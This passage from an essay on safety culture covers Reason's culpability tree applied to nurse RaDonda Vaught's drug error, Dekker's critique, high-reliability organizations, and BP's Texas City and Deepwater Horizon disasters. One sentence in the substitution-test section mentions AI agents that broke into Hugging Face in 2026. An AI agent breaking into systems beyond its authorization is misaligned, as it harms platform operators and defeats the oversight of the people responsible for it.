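| 4. Did the person knowingly violate safe operating procedures? | Possible reckless violation if the procedures were available, workable, intelligible and correct; otherwise a system-induced violation | Go to question 5 |
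| 5. Does the act pass the substitution test? | Go to question 7 | Go to question 6 |
| 6. Were training, selection or experience deficient? | System-induced error | Possible negligent error |
| 7. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? | Blameless, but retraining or counseling may help | Blameless |

The mitigation in the third question covers cases like that of a co-pilot who misheard an instruction while approaching Nairobi in 1975 and set the autopilot to level out about 300 feet below the airfield. The captain pulled up just in time. The co-pilot was treating himself for a tapeworm with unauthorized drugs that caused drowsiness. Reason considered this wrong but less blameworthy than taking drugs for fun.

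Most people who break a rule do not want anyone to get hurt, so Reason thought their blame depends mainly on the rule. A worker may have had to break a wrong or unworkable rule to get the job done, but breaking a good rule that was easy to follow may have been reckless. Reason added that a slip is more blameworthy if the person was knowingly breaking a rule at the time, because people should realize that breaking rules makes errors more likely.

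The investigator next applies the substitution test, judging whether a comparable person would probably have acted the same way. The investigator should consider only what the person could see at the time. Reason also suggested asking the person's peers whether they could be sure they would not have made a similar error. The test works best where many people do the same job. It is harder to apply to a new kind of work, such as the on-call decision at OpenAI in the case of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026.

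A person who fails the test may still not be to blame, because the organization may have put an unprepared person in the job. Reason's example was the technician whose faulty wiring of a signal box contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster in London in 1988. A properly trained technician would not have worked as he did, but he had largely taught himself and nobody had supervised him adequately, so Reason classed his act as a system-induced error. The last question does not affect blame. Some people are more absentminded than others, and an employer may help them by finding them another job.

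Reason drew the clearest line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior between substance abuse with mitigation and substance abuse without it. He considered deliberate harm and the dangerous, unmitigated use of alcohol or drugs wholly unacceptable, and thought they might be a matter for the courts. Cases ranging from mitigated substance abuse to possible negligent error fell in a gray area that required careful judgment. He regarded everything less serious as blameless unless there were aggravating factors, and he estimated that "perhaps 90 per cent or more" of unsafe acts fell into this blameless group. He based this figure on "experience" and cited no study or count, so it is an informed guess. It also includes system-induced errors, for which somebody higher up may deserve blame.

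### Recklessness and negligence

The tree uses two terms from criminal law, recklessness and negligence. A person is reckless if they foresee a danger and deliberately take an unjustifiable risk. A surgeon who knows that an operation may kill the patient is not reckless when the likely benefit justifies the risk. A person can be negligent without being aware of any danger, if a reasonable and prudent person would have foreseen the harm and avoided it. Reason gives the example of someone who picks up a gun, believing that it is unloaded, points it at another person and pulls the trigger. The belief may be sincere, but a reasonable person would have realized that the gun might be loaded.

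Vaught's lawyer relied on this difference, arguing that she could not have recklessly disregarded the warnings if she honestly believed she was holding Versed. The verdict is consistent with that argument, since the jury rejected recklessness and found negligence. But a sincere belief is no defense to negligence if a reasonable nurse would have checked it.

Reason noted that negligence had historically been a matter for civil law and was much less blameworthy than recklessness. He also rejected the view that professionals in dangerous jobs deserve no tolerance. In 1978 the English judge Lord Denning had ruled that in some jobs a single failure to meet the required standard justified dismissal. Reason pointed out that everyone in such a job will eventually fall short, so employers who applied this rule consistently would have to fire them all. Vanderbilt dismissed Vaught about a week after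 her error.

### Applying the tree to Vaught

At least three of Vaught's acts need separate judgments: using the override, taking and injecting the wrong drug, and leaving Murphey unmonitored. Nobody claimed that she wanted to harm Murphey, and the case against her did not rest on alcohol or drug use, so the first three questions are fairly easy to answer.

The override was deliberate, and the prosecution based the reckless homicide charge on it. The screen showed a notice that overrides were for urgent orders, and a sedative for a claustrophobic patient was not an emergency. But Vaught had told the nursing board that a new records system was delaying the cabinets, that the hospital had instructed nurses to use overrides to get around the delays, and that nurses could not get even a bag of fluids without one. Ethan Gulley, a former Vanderbilt nurse who testified for the prosecution, confirmed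 that all the nurses had delays in late 2017 and could use overrides to avoid them. But Terry Bosen, the hospital's medication safety officer, said the hospital had fixed the problems weeks before Murphey's death.

Even if Bosen was right, nurses who had spent months using overrides might not have stopped within a few weeks. Reason accepted that a shortcut can become so routine that people take it without deciding to. On this evidence, the override looks more like a system-induced violation than a reckless one. Someone who believes the rule was clear and workable by December will disagree, and will also judge the wrong choice of drug more harshly because Vaught made it while bypassing a safety check.

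The second act was a slip, since she meant to take one drug and took another. The rule about the five rights describes the correct result, so a nurse who believes she has the right drug also believes she is following the rule. That would answer an objection from the hospital that she knowingly broke it. A better test of blame is whether a comparable nurse would have gone from the cabinet to the injection without reading the name on the vial.

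Protesters at the courthouse thought this could happen to anyone. Janis Peterson, a retired intensive care nurse, said "It could have been me," which Kelman describes as a common refrain. Reason wanted investigators to ask a person's peers whether they could have made the same error, but people who travel to a protest are not a neutral sample. UF Health's *The Vanderbilt Case* (2022), a report from the University of Florida's hospital system, also concluded that Vaught was human and not reckless.

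The prosecution pointed to the number of warnings, but a nurse's chances of missing each one are not independent. If they were, and a competent nurse had a one in ten chance of missing each of three warnings, only one nurse in a thousand would miss all three. Once Vaught was sure that she had Versed, she had no reason to look closely at the cap or the label, so one false belief explains most of what she missed. It doesn't explain as well why she missed the powder, because Versed normally comes ready to use and she had to stop and mix this drug. Many nurses would probably have looked at the name then. Vaught told the nursing board that she had become "complacent" and "distracted", and that she had passed up several chances to check.

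If the act fails the test, the next issue is her training. The hospital trusted her to train another nurse, which suggests it considered her experienced enough. The remaining category is possible negligent error, which is close to what the jury found. But Reason put that category in his gray area and mentioned the courts only for much worse conduct. A person can accept the jury's view of the facts and still think the case did not belong in criminal court.

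Leaving the patient is easier to excuse than it first appears. Versed can also affect breathing, and standard nursing guidance is to watch a patient's reaction to a drug. But Vanderbilt's policies did not specify how or how often to monitor a patient after giving a drug, and Murphey's own nurse had reportedly told radiology that monitoring was unnecessary. If Vaught was told the same thing, another nurse in her position might well have left too.

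Because the tree covers only acts that contributed to the accident, it does not apply to the hospital's failure to report the death properly. Yet this failure did more than Vaught's error to keep other hospitals from learning about the danger.

### Dekker's objection

Sidney Dekker argued in *Just Culture: Who Gets to Draw the Line?* (2009) that schemes such as Reason's are based on a mistaken idea, that blameworthiness is a property of the act and a careful investigator can discover it. Dekker thought that it depends on who describes the act, in what language and for what purpose. The critical question for him was therefore who has the authority to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior.

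Vaught's case strongly supports him. The main facts were never in dispute, because she had admitted them, but judgments of her differed. The hospital fired her. State health officials first saw no reason to act against her, then sought to revoke her license. The prosecutor thought her worse than a drunk driver, the jury found her negligent but not reckless, and UF Health considered her neither reckless nor a criminal. The choice of whose acts to judge also mattered, since the state police looked only at hers.

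Reason had partly anticipated the objection. In an article for Australian company directors, he wrote that people made too much of where to draw the line, and that what mattered most was "how acceptable it is to all members of the organisation." If employees think the line is fair, they will report, even if another organization would draw it elsewhere. His suggestion of a jury of peers would also let them help draw it.

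By this standard the prosecution failed badly. Hundreds of nurses and other supporters gathered outside the courthouse and cheered when they heard Vaught would not go to prison. But an employer can decide only how it treats its own staff and cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, which is why Denmark needed a law to protect its controllers and pilots. Acceptance by the workforce also leaves out people outside the organization, including those who get hurt and their families. Murphey's son told the court that his mother would not have wanted Vaught in prison, while his father wanted the maximum sentence.

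Dekker is right that it matters who judges, but the criteria are still useful. A jury of nurses would still need to know what question to answer, and the substitution test is a better guide than the severity of the harm. Without agreed questions, the decision would depend even more on who made it.

### Restorative just culture

Dekker's alternative borrows from restorative justice, which brings offenders and victims together to repair harm. Investigators establish who has been hurt, what they need and who is obliged to provide it, whereas in a conventional inquiry they establish which rule somebody broke, how serious the breach was and what the penalty should be. The people hurt include patients, their relatives and the employee who made the error. Employees are still accountable, mainly by explaining what happened and helping to put it right.

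In Vaught's case, a restorative process would have brought her and the family together early on. Instead, the hospital fired her and paid for the family's silence, and she apologized to them at the sentencing hearing, more than four years after the death. A restorative process cannot guarantee reconciliation, however. A widower who wants the maximum sentence may not want to take part, and an employer still needs some way to remove a dangerous employee.

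Mersey Care, a National Health Service trust that provides mental health and community care around Liverpool, adopted the approach in 2016. Kaur, De Boer and colleagues (2019) compared its records from before and after the change in *Restorative Just Culture*. Suspensions and dismissals fell, reports of adverse events rose, and more staff felt encouraged to seek support. Salary costs fell by about £4 million a year after adjustments, and legal and termination costs also fell. Kaur and colleagues credited half of the savings to the new approach and estimated its total benefit at about £2.5 million, or 1 percent of the trust's costs.

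These results are encouraging but weak as evidence. Suspensions fell partly because managers had decided to suspend fewer people. The study had no comparison trust, and crediting half of the savings was an assumption. The five authors included the trust's chief executive, its head of human resources and Dekker. The rise in reports is the most relevant finding for Reason's theory, but a report count cannot show whether care became safer.

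### Whether prosecutions reduce reporting

Nursing organizations predicted that the conviction would make nurses hide their errors. The American Nurses Association called it a "dangerous precedent" that criminalized honest reporting. Vaught's own report did not start the criminal case, which followed the anonymous tip, but prosecutors did use her candor against her. They played the jury a recording of her admitting the error to investigators. A nurse who followed the trial could reasonably conclude that it is safer to say nothing.

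These were predictions, and there is little direct evidence from nursing. Theresa Collins, a nurse from Georgia, told Kelman that she would stop using overrides for anything beyond basic saline, even if patients had to wait. This would change how she gives drugs, not what she reports, but it suggests that a prosecution in one state can affect care in another. Vaught said that she had never regretted telling the truth. *Nurse convicted in patient’s death turns fatal drug error into a cautionary tale* (Farmer, 2026) describes how she has since used her story to warn others.

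Reason's summary of research on punishment also gives grounds to doubt the trial's value. He concluded that delayed punishment generally fails to improve behavior and causes resentment among the people punished and those who fear they could be next. He did favor punishing the few habitual rule-breakers, but Vaught's colleagues gave no sign of seeing her as one.

Aviation offers better evidence. Dutch prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers over a near miss at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in 1998, and according to Dekker, controllers then reported half as many incidents. In Denmark, reporting rose after the country protected people from prosecution based on their own reports. Neither country had a comparison group, but together the two cases make it likely that the threat of prosecution suppresses reporting. The effect could be stronger in hospitals, because a nurse who gives the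 wrong drug may be the only person who knows, whereas radar may record a controller's error even if the controller does not report it.

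## When rank gives way to expertise: aircraft carriers and air traffic control

The radiology nurses at Vanderbilt recognized that Charlene Murphey would need monitoring, but the decision stayed with her own nurse. In Reason's flexible culture, the decision would have passed to whoever best understood the danger. He based this component on field research that a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began in the mid-1980s.

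### The Berkeley research

The psychologist Karlene Roberts, the physicist Gene Rochlin and the political scientist Todd La Porte, a former Marine Corps pilot, founded the group, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist then at the University of Texas, soon joined them.

Earlier studies had generally concluded that most organizations doing complex, hazardous work at speed would eventually fail spectacularly. The Berkeley researchers looked for organizations that did such work with very few accidents and went to see how they managed it. They studied air traffic control, a Californian nuclear power plant and two US Navy aircraft carriers, on which La Porte had arranged fieldwork. Reason drew mainly on a 1991 paper by La Porte and Paula Consolini.

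These high-reliability organizations had to avoid any failure big enough to destroy them while also coping with bursts of very high demand. Managers of electric utilities and air traffic control credited their good records to long training, careful selection and stable teams. The carriers were especially puzzling. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) reported in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* that the Navy performed very well with a young and largely inexperienced crew. Half of a carrier's officers left each year, and the ship had to rebuild its working organization about every 18 months.

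### From routine to high tempo

In quiet periods, the carrier and the air traffic control center both looked like ordinary bureaucracies, with a clear chain of command and a reliance on tested procedures. Reason wrote in *Engineering a Safety Culture* that staff had little to decide except which procedure to apply. Any error led to an immediate investigation, which the Navy called a "hot washup." Staff could propose changes to faulty procedures, but managers discouraged learning by trial and error wherever a small mistake could quickly grow into a disaster.

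La Porte and Consolini described how this changed aboard a carrier when about 70 of its 90 aircraft were flying missions. As the pace rose, sailors paid less attention to rank and more to who knew the job. The experts were often chiefs, senior enlisted sailors who rank below every officer. The chiefs would "advise commanders, gently direct lieutenants and cow ensigns," the most junior officers. People asked one another more often how things were going and sometimes argued. When the pace slackened, authority returned to the officers.

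The controllers faced a similar surge when the wind changed. Aircraft take off and land into the wind, so a change in its direction can force controllers to reroute traffic over a whole region. The center the researchers observed had to do this around three major airports, two large military air bases and five smaller airfields. Losing separation between aircraft, La Porte and Consolini wrote, was "too awful to trust to rules alone." As the change approached, controllers gathered in small groups around the radar screens and worked out the best way to handle the traffic. They offered suggestions to the colleagues directing the aircraft and compared what they saw with the simulations they had practiced. Supervisors kept their formal authority, but the most skilled controllers dominated the decisions.

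Reason added a story he had come across about a highly rated US Army unit in the Korean War. Its senior sergeants recognized that they were not good at leading men in action, so in combat a few enlisted men took local command. Afterward these men willingly followed the sergeants again, because they respected the sergeants' skill in everyday soldiering. The story is only an anecdote, but it helps to explain why authority returns to the senior sergeants after combat, since the people who are good in a crisis are not necessarily the best at running the unit the rest of the time.

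### Why strict training comes first

If many people make their own decisions in an emergency, they may get in one another's way. In *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (1987), Weick argued that an organization has to centralize before it can safely decentralize. Everyone first learns to base decisions on the same assumptions and to weigh the same things. They can then act separately in ways that still fit together.

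Two pilots flying straight toward each other can avoid a collision without talking because each has learned to turn right and expects the other to do the same. Weick extended this idea to situations that no rule covers, where people have to rely on a common understanding of what matters most. He thought that such an understanding, unlike detailed regulations, does not require supervisors to watch everybody and still gives guidance in an emergency that has never happened before.

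Shared assumptions can also be wrong, and then everybody makes the same mistake. In Reason's account, the Chernobyl operators had all learned that they had little to fear. Weick's partial answer was to build teams from people with different specialties and experience, because together they notice more than similar people would. Such teams are compatible with common training if their members agree on how to respond to a danger but differ in which dangers they are likely to spot. Weick also valued storytelling. Where trial and error is too dangerous, people can learn from accounts of other people's near misses.

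Reason found the same combination of strictness and freedom in the German army, which trained junior commanders to achieve their superiors' goals with or without orders. He thought the civilian equivalent was a first-line supervisor with long experience of the jobs being done, the respect of the workforce and the backing of management. He accepted the apparent paradox that people can safely set rank aside only where a strong, disciplined hierarchy already exists.

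### The conditions for deferring to experts

Reason and Weick did not draw up a list of conditions, but the carrier and the control center had five things in common that made the change of authority workable:

- Everyone could tell when to switch, because a mass launch or a change of wind was obvious to the whole team.
- People already knew who was best at the job, so they did not have to settle this during the emergency.
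- Feedback was fast. A controller could soon see whether a new route was working, and colleagues could correct a bad decision before it did much harm.
- The staff had practiced the work together for a long time, or had at least trained to the same standard.
- They agreed that control would return to the normal hierarchy when the pace slackened.

If nothing obvious triggers the shift in authority, the expert must first convince the boss that the situation is abnormal, and until then the boss decides. This could be a serious problem in a research organization, where a hazard may develop slowly. Without fast feedback, colleagues may follow the most confident person, who is not necessarily the most competent. If nobody has agreed how authority will return to the manager, he or she may see deferring to a subordinate as a permanent loss of power and refuse.

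Long practice together seems the least essential of the five. A carrier whose officers change so quickly cannot depend on people knowing one another well, so it has to rely more on standard jobs and training, which let a newcomer fit in and the rest of the crew know what to expect.

### A trauma center

Klein, Ziegert and colleagues (2006), in *Dynamic Delegation*, studied an even less stable workforce, the teams that stabilize badly injured patients at an American trauma center. Knowledge at Wharton identifies the center as the Shock Trauma Center in Baltimore and reports that the US Army funded the study. The researchers interviewed 33 staff members and spent more than 250 hours watching the treatment of about 175 patients. Each team worked together for 15 to 60 minutes, and some members might never have met before.

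Any of three doctors could lead a team. The attending surgeon was the most senior, followed by the fellow, who had finished basic specialist training, and then the resident, who was still in it. Only one led at a time, but the role could pass to another within minutes. In one case, a surgeon sat about eight feet from a car-crash victim, drinking a soda and making notes, while the fellow ran the team. When the patient moaned in pain, the surgeon went to the bedside, questioned the fellow, ordered some tests and returned to his chair.

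Senior doctors at the trauma center let their juniors lead routine cases and took over when a case was urgent or unfamiliar, whereas authority on the carrier moved down the ranks at such times. The direction probably differed because a surgeon's rank closely follows training and experience, while a chief may know much more about a particular job on the ship than a young officer does. In both places, the most skilled people took charge when the stakes were highest.

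The trauma nurses were a partial exception. They ranked below the residents but often knew more, and they would tell a resident to stop, or fetch the attending surgeon. New residents complained every month that the nurses had too much power. The senior doctors backed the nurses, and one said he would sign for their actions as if he had ordered them himself. A nurse with this support would have been in a much stronger position than the radiology nurses at Vanderbilt.

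The trauma center met most of the same conditions as the carrier. A patient's collapse was an unmistakable trigger, the effects of treatment soon showed, and everyone accepted that a senior doctor could take control or give it back at any time. A standard manual for the first minutes of treatment partly made up for the team's lack of practice together. But the study covered only one center and did not measure whether patients did better under this system. Klein and colleagues also doubted that the system would help a team be creative or learn as a group, because it reinforces differences in status.

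A 2001 study of firefighters by Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts offers a closer parallel to the carrier. In large fires, authority could pass to a subordinate who knew more about the problem than the officers above. This extends the finding to another civilian service, although Roberts was one of the original Berkeley researchers.

### Few sites, and favorable ones

The Berkeley group studied only a few organizations and picked them because they had not failed. Without a comparison group, the researchers could not establish that shifting authority to experts made these organizations safe, because organizations with many accidents might do the same. A clean record can also be luck. An organization with a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe each year has about a 2 in 3 chance of getting through 40 years without one.

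The Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and only seven in 2015, but these figures are inconclusive because they cover naval aviation as a whole and better aircraft and ships must account for some of the improvement. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) also criticized the high-reliability researchers for confusing reliability with safety. For example, a carrier that launches every aircraft on schedule is reliable, but on some days it would be safer to launch none.

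Carrier crews were young and changed constantly, so the researchers had good reason to ask what kept the accident rate down. Their observations are strong evidence that large organizations can move authority to experts and back again, but much weaker evidence about how many accidents this prevents.

Reason thought it was "probably no coincidence" that all the organizations had military backgrounds. Many of the nuclear plant's operators and supervisors, for example, had served in the nuclear Navy. People used to ranks and procedures may find it easier to set them aside briefly without confusion. The trauma center shows that the staff need not be military, though one of its surgeons compared its hierarchy to the military's. None of these studies shows that the method works where ranks are vague and people write their own procedures.

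Deferring to experts also costs money. A control center can gather its best people around a busy screen only if it can spare them from other work, and both organizations invested heavily in training. The trauma center reduced the cost by training doctors on real cases, but it needed experienced nurses and surgeons to catch the trainees' mistakes. A company on a tight budget could copy the practice and leave out the training that makes it safe.

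### Sagan's objection

The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), tested the optimistic view of high reliability against the history of American nuclear weapons. The sociologist Charles Perrow had proposed a rival theory of "normal accidents," in which some accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene.

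The nuclear forces had backup systems and strict discipline, two of the features that scholars associated with high reliability. Yet Sagan found records of close calls in formerly classified archives. On October 28, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba toward Florida. Officers in Colorado learned that it was a false alarm only after no explosion occurred. A test tape simulating an attack had been running when a satellite came into view. The military had hurriedly turned this radar toward Cuba to provide extra warning, but doing so had created a new danger.

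Sagan's most damaging finding for Reason's scheme is that confusion, political maneuvering and sometimes cover-ups limited what the organizations learned from such events. Discipline can make people follow procedures, but it can also make them protect their unit and their superiors. If high-reliability organizations hide failures, researchers who visit them may judge them too favorably.

La Porte and Rochlin disputed Sagan's account of their theory in a 1994 exchange. Defenders of high reliability theory can also point out that no American nuclear weapon has ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion, although in some close calls very few safeguards remained to prevent one.

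A more convincing defense is that the two bodies of research covered different kinds of failure. Hundreds of people can see a crash on a flight deck, so the crew can hardly conceal it and will quickly learn from it. Only a few people may know about a false alarm in a nuclear command post, and secrecy rules may stop them from discussing it. The Berkeley findings may therefore be right about visible, frequent dangers but of little use for understanding rare, hidden ones.

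The nuclear weapons program also shows how slowly experts can prevail when no emergency forces a decision. The American Scholar's *On the Brink* describes how engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, including Bob Peurifoy and Stan Spray, designed new safety systems for the weapons and fought a "tendency to cover up failures." Senior Air Force officers and civilians often opposed the changes for fear of reducing military readiness. After a Titan missile exploded in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas, in 1980, the secretary of the Air Force called the missile system "perfectly safe." The engineers eventually persuaded the Pentagon to install their systems, but they had to work through the ordinary hierarchy, without a launch or a change of wind to make their superiors defer to them.

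## Staying wary when nothing goes wrong: BP at Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

A clean record can mislead an organization's managers as easily as it misleads visiting researchers. In the years before 2005, BP's oil refinery at Texas City, near Houston, had a very low injury rate. BP's refining executives considered intervening further but held back because the rate was improving. On March 23, 2005, an explosion at the refinery killed 15 people and injured 180.

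### The explosion at Texas City

According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), operators were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower that morning after maintenance. They had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row and were probably tired. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into the tower without letting any out, contrary to the written procedure. The gauge showed the level falling while the tower was overfilling, and a separate high-level alarm did not go off.

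The liquid reached the top and ran into a pipe that led down to the relief valves. The valves opened for six minutes and released the liquid into a drum with a tall stack open to the air. It shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of vapor, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

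People at the refinery had known about many of these weaknesses. Managers knew before the startup that the level gauge and two other pieces of equipment were faulty. In 2002, BP engineers had proposed connecting the stack to a flare, which would have burned the escaping vapor safely, but the company chose a cheaper option. Over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups. Operators did not report this, and managers did not look for it in the computer records. They had grown used to the high levels, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance.

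### What an injury rate measures

BP judged safety mainly by the number of injuries serious enough that American law required it to record them. Most of these injuries come from accidents to individuals, such as falls and vehicle crashes. Explosions have different causes, such as corroded pipes and broken alarms, and are too rare to affect the injury figure in most years. If a refinery's yearly chance of a fatal explosion rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, it would still have no fatal explosion in 19 years out of 20, and in those years its injury figure would probably look the same as before.

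After the accident, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former secretary of state James Baker, reviewed all five of BP's American refineries. It concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of major accidents. BP's 2005 refinery performance report tracked eight measures, four on deaths, injuries or driving accidents and four on the environment.

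Other figures were much worse. Between 2002 and 2004, leaks from pipes or tanks at Texas City rose from 399 to 607 a year. Such leaks are possible precursors of worse accidents, and engineers can use them to estimate how likely those accidents are. Over the same period, the share of process safety tasks that staff completed on time fell from 95 to 79 percent. (Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases.) The manager responsible said the share had fallen since 2003, when BP stopped counting it toward bonuses.

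Reason described an older case of an organization rewarding the wrong kind of excellence. In the late nineteenth century, the Royal Navy had no major war to fight and judged captains by how brightly their ships shone. Crews took watertight doors off their hinges and polished them until they no longer kept water out.

The wider oil industry gave prizes on a similar basis. Safety+Health's *A ‘significant and disturbing trend’* reports that the refiners' trade association gave Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, a gold award for safety in 2006 and 2007. In April 2010 an explosion there killed seven workers. A low injury rate provides almost no information about the risk of an explosion. It is not a warning sign either, because people remember such cases for their irony, and many refineries with few injuries never explode.

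### The people who were worried

Texas City had plenty of other warnings. In 2004, a pipe burst in March and started a fire that caused $30 million in damage, a contractor died in a fall in May, and two more workers died in September. Yet in July, after the fire and the first death, the refinery's managers told BP's head of refining and marketing that they had achieved their "best ever" injury rate. They also proposed to save money by relying more on staff and less on new equipment, while acknowledging that this meant working within a "shrinking margin for human error."

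In August the refinery's process safety manager had warned colleagues that major accidents are easy to ignore because they are infrequent, and that this can make preventing them seem less urgent. The manager used terms from high-reliability research, including "mindfulness" and "preoccupation with failure."

Late in 2004 the head of the refinery hired the Telos Group, a consulting firm, which surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. The consultants reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents." They had never seen such intense worry among the people "closest to the valve." Workers thought their managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about explosions. An injury counted against the manager in charge at the time, while the consequences of poor maintenance might appear only after another manager had taken over.

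In February 2005 the health and safety manager wrote, "I truly believe that we are on the verge of something bigger happening." That month, refinery managers presented the survey's main findings to two senior BP executives. On March 17, six days before the tower exploded, the head of the refinery told supervisors about the survey but added that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever."

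The refinery had also introduced a "Just Culture" policy in 2004. As written, it resembled Reason's just culture, since it punished willful violations but not genuine mistakes. But the head of the refinery presented it as part of a "culture of discipline" and increased the use of punishment. The refinery's plan for 2005 listed as a major risk that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences." The fear may have been older than the policy, which had evidently not removed it.

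### Deepwater Horizon

Five years later, another BP operation with a good injury record had a disaster. On April 20, 2010, executives from BP and Transocean visited the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP was leasing from Transocean in the Gulf of Mexico. They came partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work. That night oil and gas burst from the well and exploded, killing 11 workers.

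The presidential commission that investigated the disaster reported in 2011 that the crew had received a clear warning that evening. They had cemented the bottom of the well and ran a negative pressure test to check whether the cement would keep oil and gas out. In this test, a crew lowers the pressure inside the well. If the well is sealed, the pressure stays down and nothing flows.

The crew let the pressure in the drill pipe down to zero several times, and each time it rose again, once to 1,400 pounds per square inch. One of them attributed this to a "bladder effect," in which heavy drilling fluid above a closed rubber seal presses on the fluid below. They then repeated the test on a smaller pipe, the kill line, and nothing flowed for 30 minutes, though the drill pipe still showed 1,400 pounds. Both pipes led into the same well and should have shown the same pressure, but the crew accepted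 the reassuring result from the kill line and declared the test a success. Experts consulted by the commission rejected the bladder explanation.

The crew had no standard procedure for carrying out or interpreting the test, so they had to work out for themselves what an odd reading meant. Unlike the figure BP's executives relied on at Texas City, the test checked for the right thing and its result could have alerted the crew to the danger, but they explained it away.

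### Where the idea of chronic unease comes from

Reason's point that safe operation gives people nothing to notice came from Weick, who called safety a "dynamic non-event." Safety is dynamic because people must keep making adjustments for work to go well. If an operator distrusts a gauge, checks the tower and stops the pump in time, there may be no sign afterward that anything was wrong.

Flin, in *Enhancing Safety Performance*, traces the idea of chronic unease to a 1987 remark by Weick about the loss of a Norwegian oil rig. Weick wrote that reliability requires "a chronic suspicion that small deviations may enlarge." Reason introduced the term ten years later to mean the opposite of complacency. Neither defined it precisely enough to measure.

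Fruhen, Flin and McLeod (2014), in *Chronic unease for safety in managers*, tried to supply a definition. They searched the literature for the term, found descriptions in only nine articles, and sorted what these contained into five components:

- Pessimism is a tendency to expect failures.
- Propensity to worry is a tendency to react emotionally to the possibility of failure.
- Vigilance is the ability to stay alert for signs of trouble over long periods.
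- Requisite imagination is the ability to foresee what might go wrong.
- Flexible thinking is the ability to consider a problem in several different ways.

Fruhen and Flin (2016), in *‘Chronic unease’ for safety in senior managers*, interviewed 27 senior managers from energy companies and looked for the five components of chronic unease in their answers. Flexible thinking came up most often, followed by pessimism, worry, vigilance and requisite imagination. The managers described unease as good for safety, both good and bad for their teams, and bad for the business and for themselves.

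The interviews show that managers recognize these ideas and can describe them in practice, but they cannot show that the five components belong together as one state of mind, because the researchers started with the list and looked for matches. How often a manager mentions something is also a poor guide to how much it matters. People may talk more readily about flexible thinking than about worry because it is more flattering. A multinational oil and gas company that was already teaching "respectful unease" to its operating staff sponsored the research to learn how the idea applied to senior managers.

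### A trait of managers or a product of routines

Fruhen and Flin classify pessimism and worry as personality traits and the other three components as mental abilities. A company can train abilities but mostly has to select people for their traits. Flin regards it as an open question whether managers can develop chronic unease, and suggests that it may matter more for choosing managers than for training them. Training may still help with flexible thinking. After an Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, European regulators required airlines to train crews to question their assumptions and avoid relying too much on standard solutions.

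The process safety manager, the health and safety manager and many of the workers at Texas City were uneasy, so a lack of worry does not easily explain the explosion. The head of the refinery accepted the survey's "brutal facts" and argued against a 25 percent cut in his capital budget, winning back less than half of it. Yet in the month of the explosion he praised the site's safety performance. A fixed trait does not easily explain both responses. He had one set of information about the equipment and another that determined bonuses, and he responded to each.

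Rank also seems to have mattered. In 2006 the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel asked staff whether refinery managers gave process safety a high priority through actions and not just slogans. At Texas City, 29 percent of operators disagreed, compared with 6 percent of operations managers. At BP's refinery in Toledo, Ohio, the figures were 54 and 12 percent. The managers were partly judging themselves, which may explain some of the gap, but unease can clearly be common among operators even when few managers share it.

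Reason thought that the right data were the best way to keep people wary. BP's experience only partly supports this. The company collected data on leaks and decided in 2003 to monitor them across the company, but the panel concluded that BP either did not understand the figures or did not accept what they implied. Employees at Texas City reported to the consultants that they had pointed out dangerous conditions and been told that "the unit cannot come down now." Data are more likely to change a decision if managers have agreed beforehand what they will do about a bad result. For example, a rule could forbid anyone to start a tower with a faulty level gauge, however late the work is running.

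Rules like these make wariness depend less on anyone's mood, but somebody still has to enforce them. BP already required a safety review before each startup. The review would have cleared the contractors out of the area, but nobody carried it out.

### When unease does harm

Flin proposes that managers do best with a moderate amount of unease, drawing on a 1977 theory of decisions under stress by the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann. In their account, people under moderate stress search carefully for a solution, while people close to panic act on impulse or keep changing their minds. The right level would differ from person to person, which makes the proposal hard to test. Flin also points out that extreme anxiety may be justified, because the manager may be facing risks that nobody has under control.

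False alarms are a separate problem and can wear down even a calm person. Suppose one startup in 1,000 is dangerous, and a check catches nearly all the dangerous ones but also flags 5 percent of the safe ones. In 1,000 startups, operators would get about 50 false alarms and one real one. They would soon learn that the alarm is almost always wrong.

It could still be worth stopping every time. Texas City cost more than $1.5 billion, so if stopping reliably prevented an accident of that size when the danger was real, 51 stops would pay for themselves even if each cost about $29 million, without counting the lives saved. The alarm figures are invented, but real policies can also be right on average and feel pointless nearly every time people follow them. One way to reduce the strain is to respond to the first alarm with a cheap check, such as a second, independent measurement of the level, and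 to stop the work only if doubt remains.

### Unease and accident rates

Fruhen and Flin recorded managers' belief that unease improves safety. They did not compare accident rates at sites with more and less uneasy managers, so their study does not show that the managers are right.

Such a comparison would also be easy to misread, because danger makes workers uneasy. In 2005 Toledo had 99 leaks, more than five times as many as any of BP's other American refineries except Texas City, and a year later its operators were the most doubtful about management's commitment. They had probably noticed the leaks, but a researcher who simply compared the refineries might conclude that workers' worry causes leaks. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) connects Texas City with a fatal fire at Toledo in 2022, but that was 16 years after the survey, too long for the survey to count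 as a prediction.

A better study would measure managers' unease at many sites with similar equipment and then track leaks and other serious failures for several years. It would have to account for each site's initial condition and for the possibility that wary managers record more leaks because they look harder for them.

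## Estimating a catastrophe that has hardly ever happened: precursors in nuclear power

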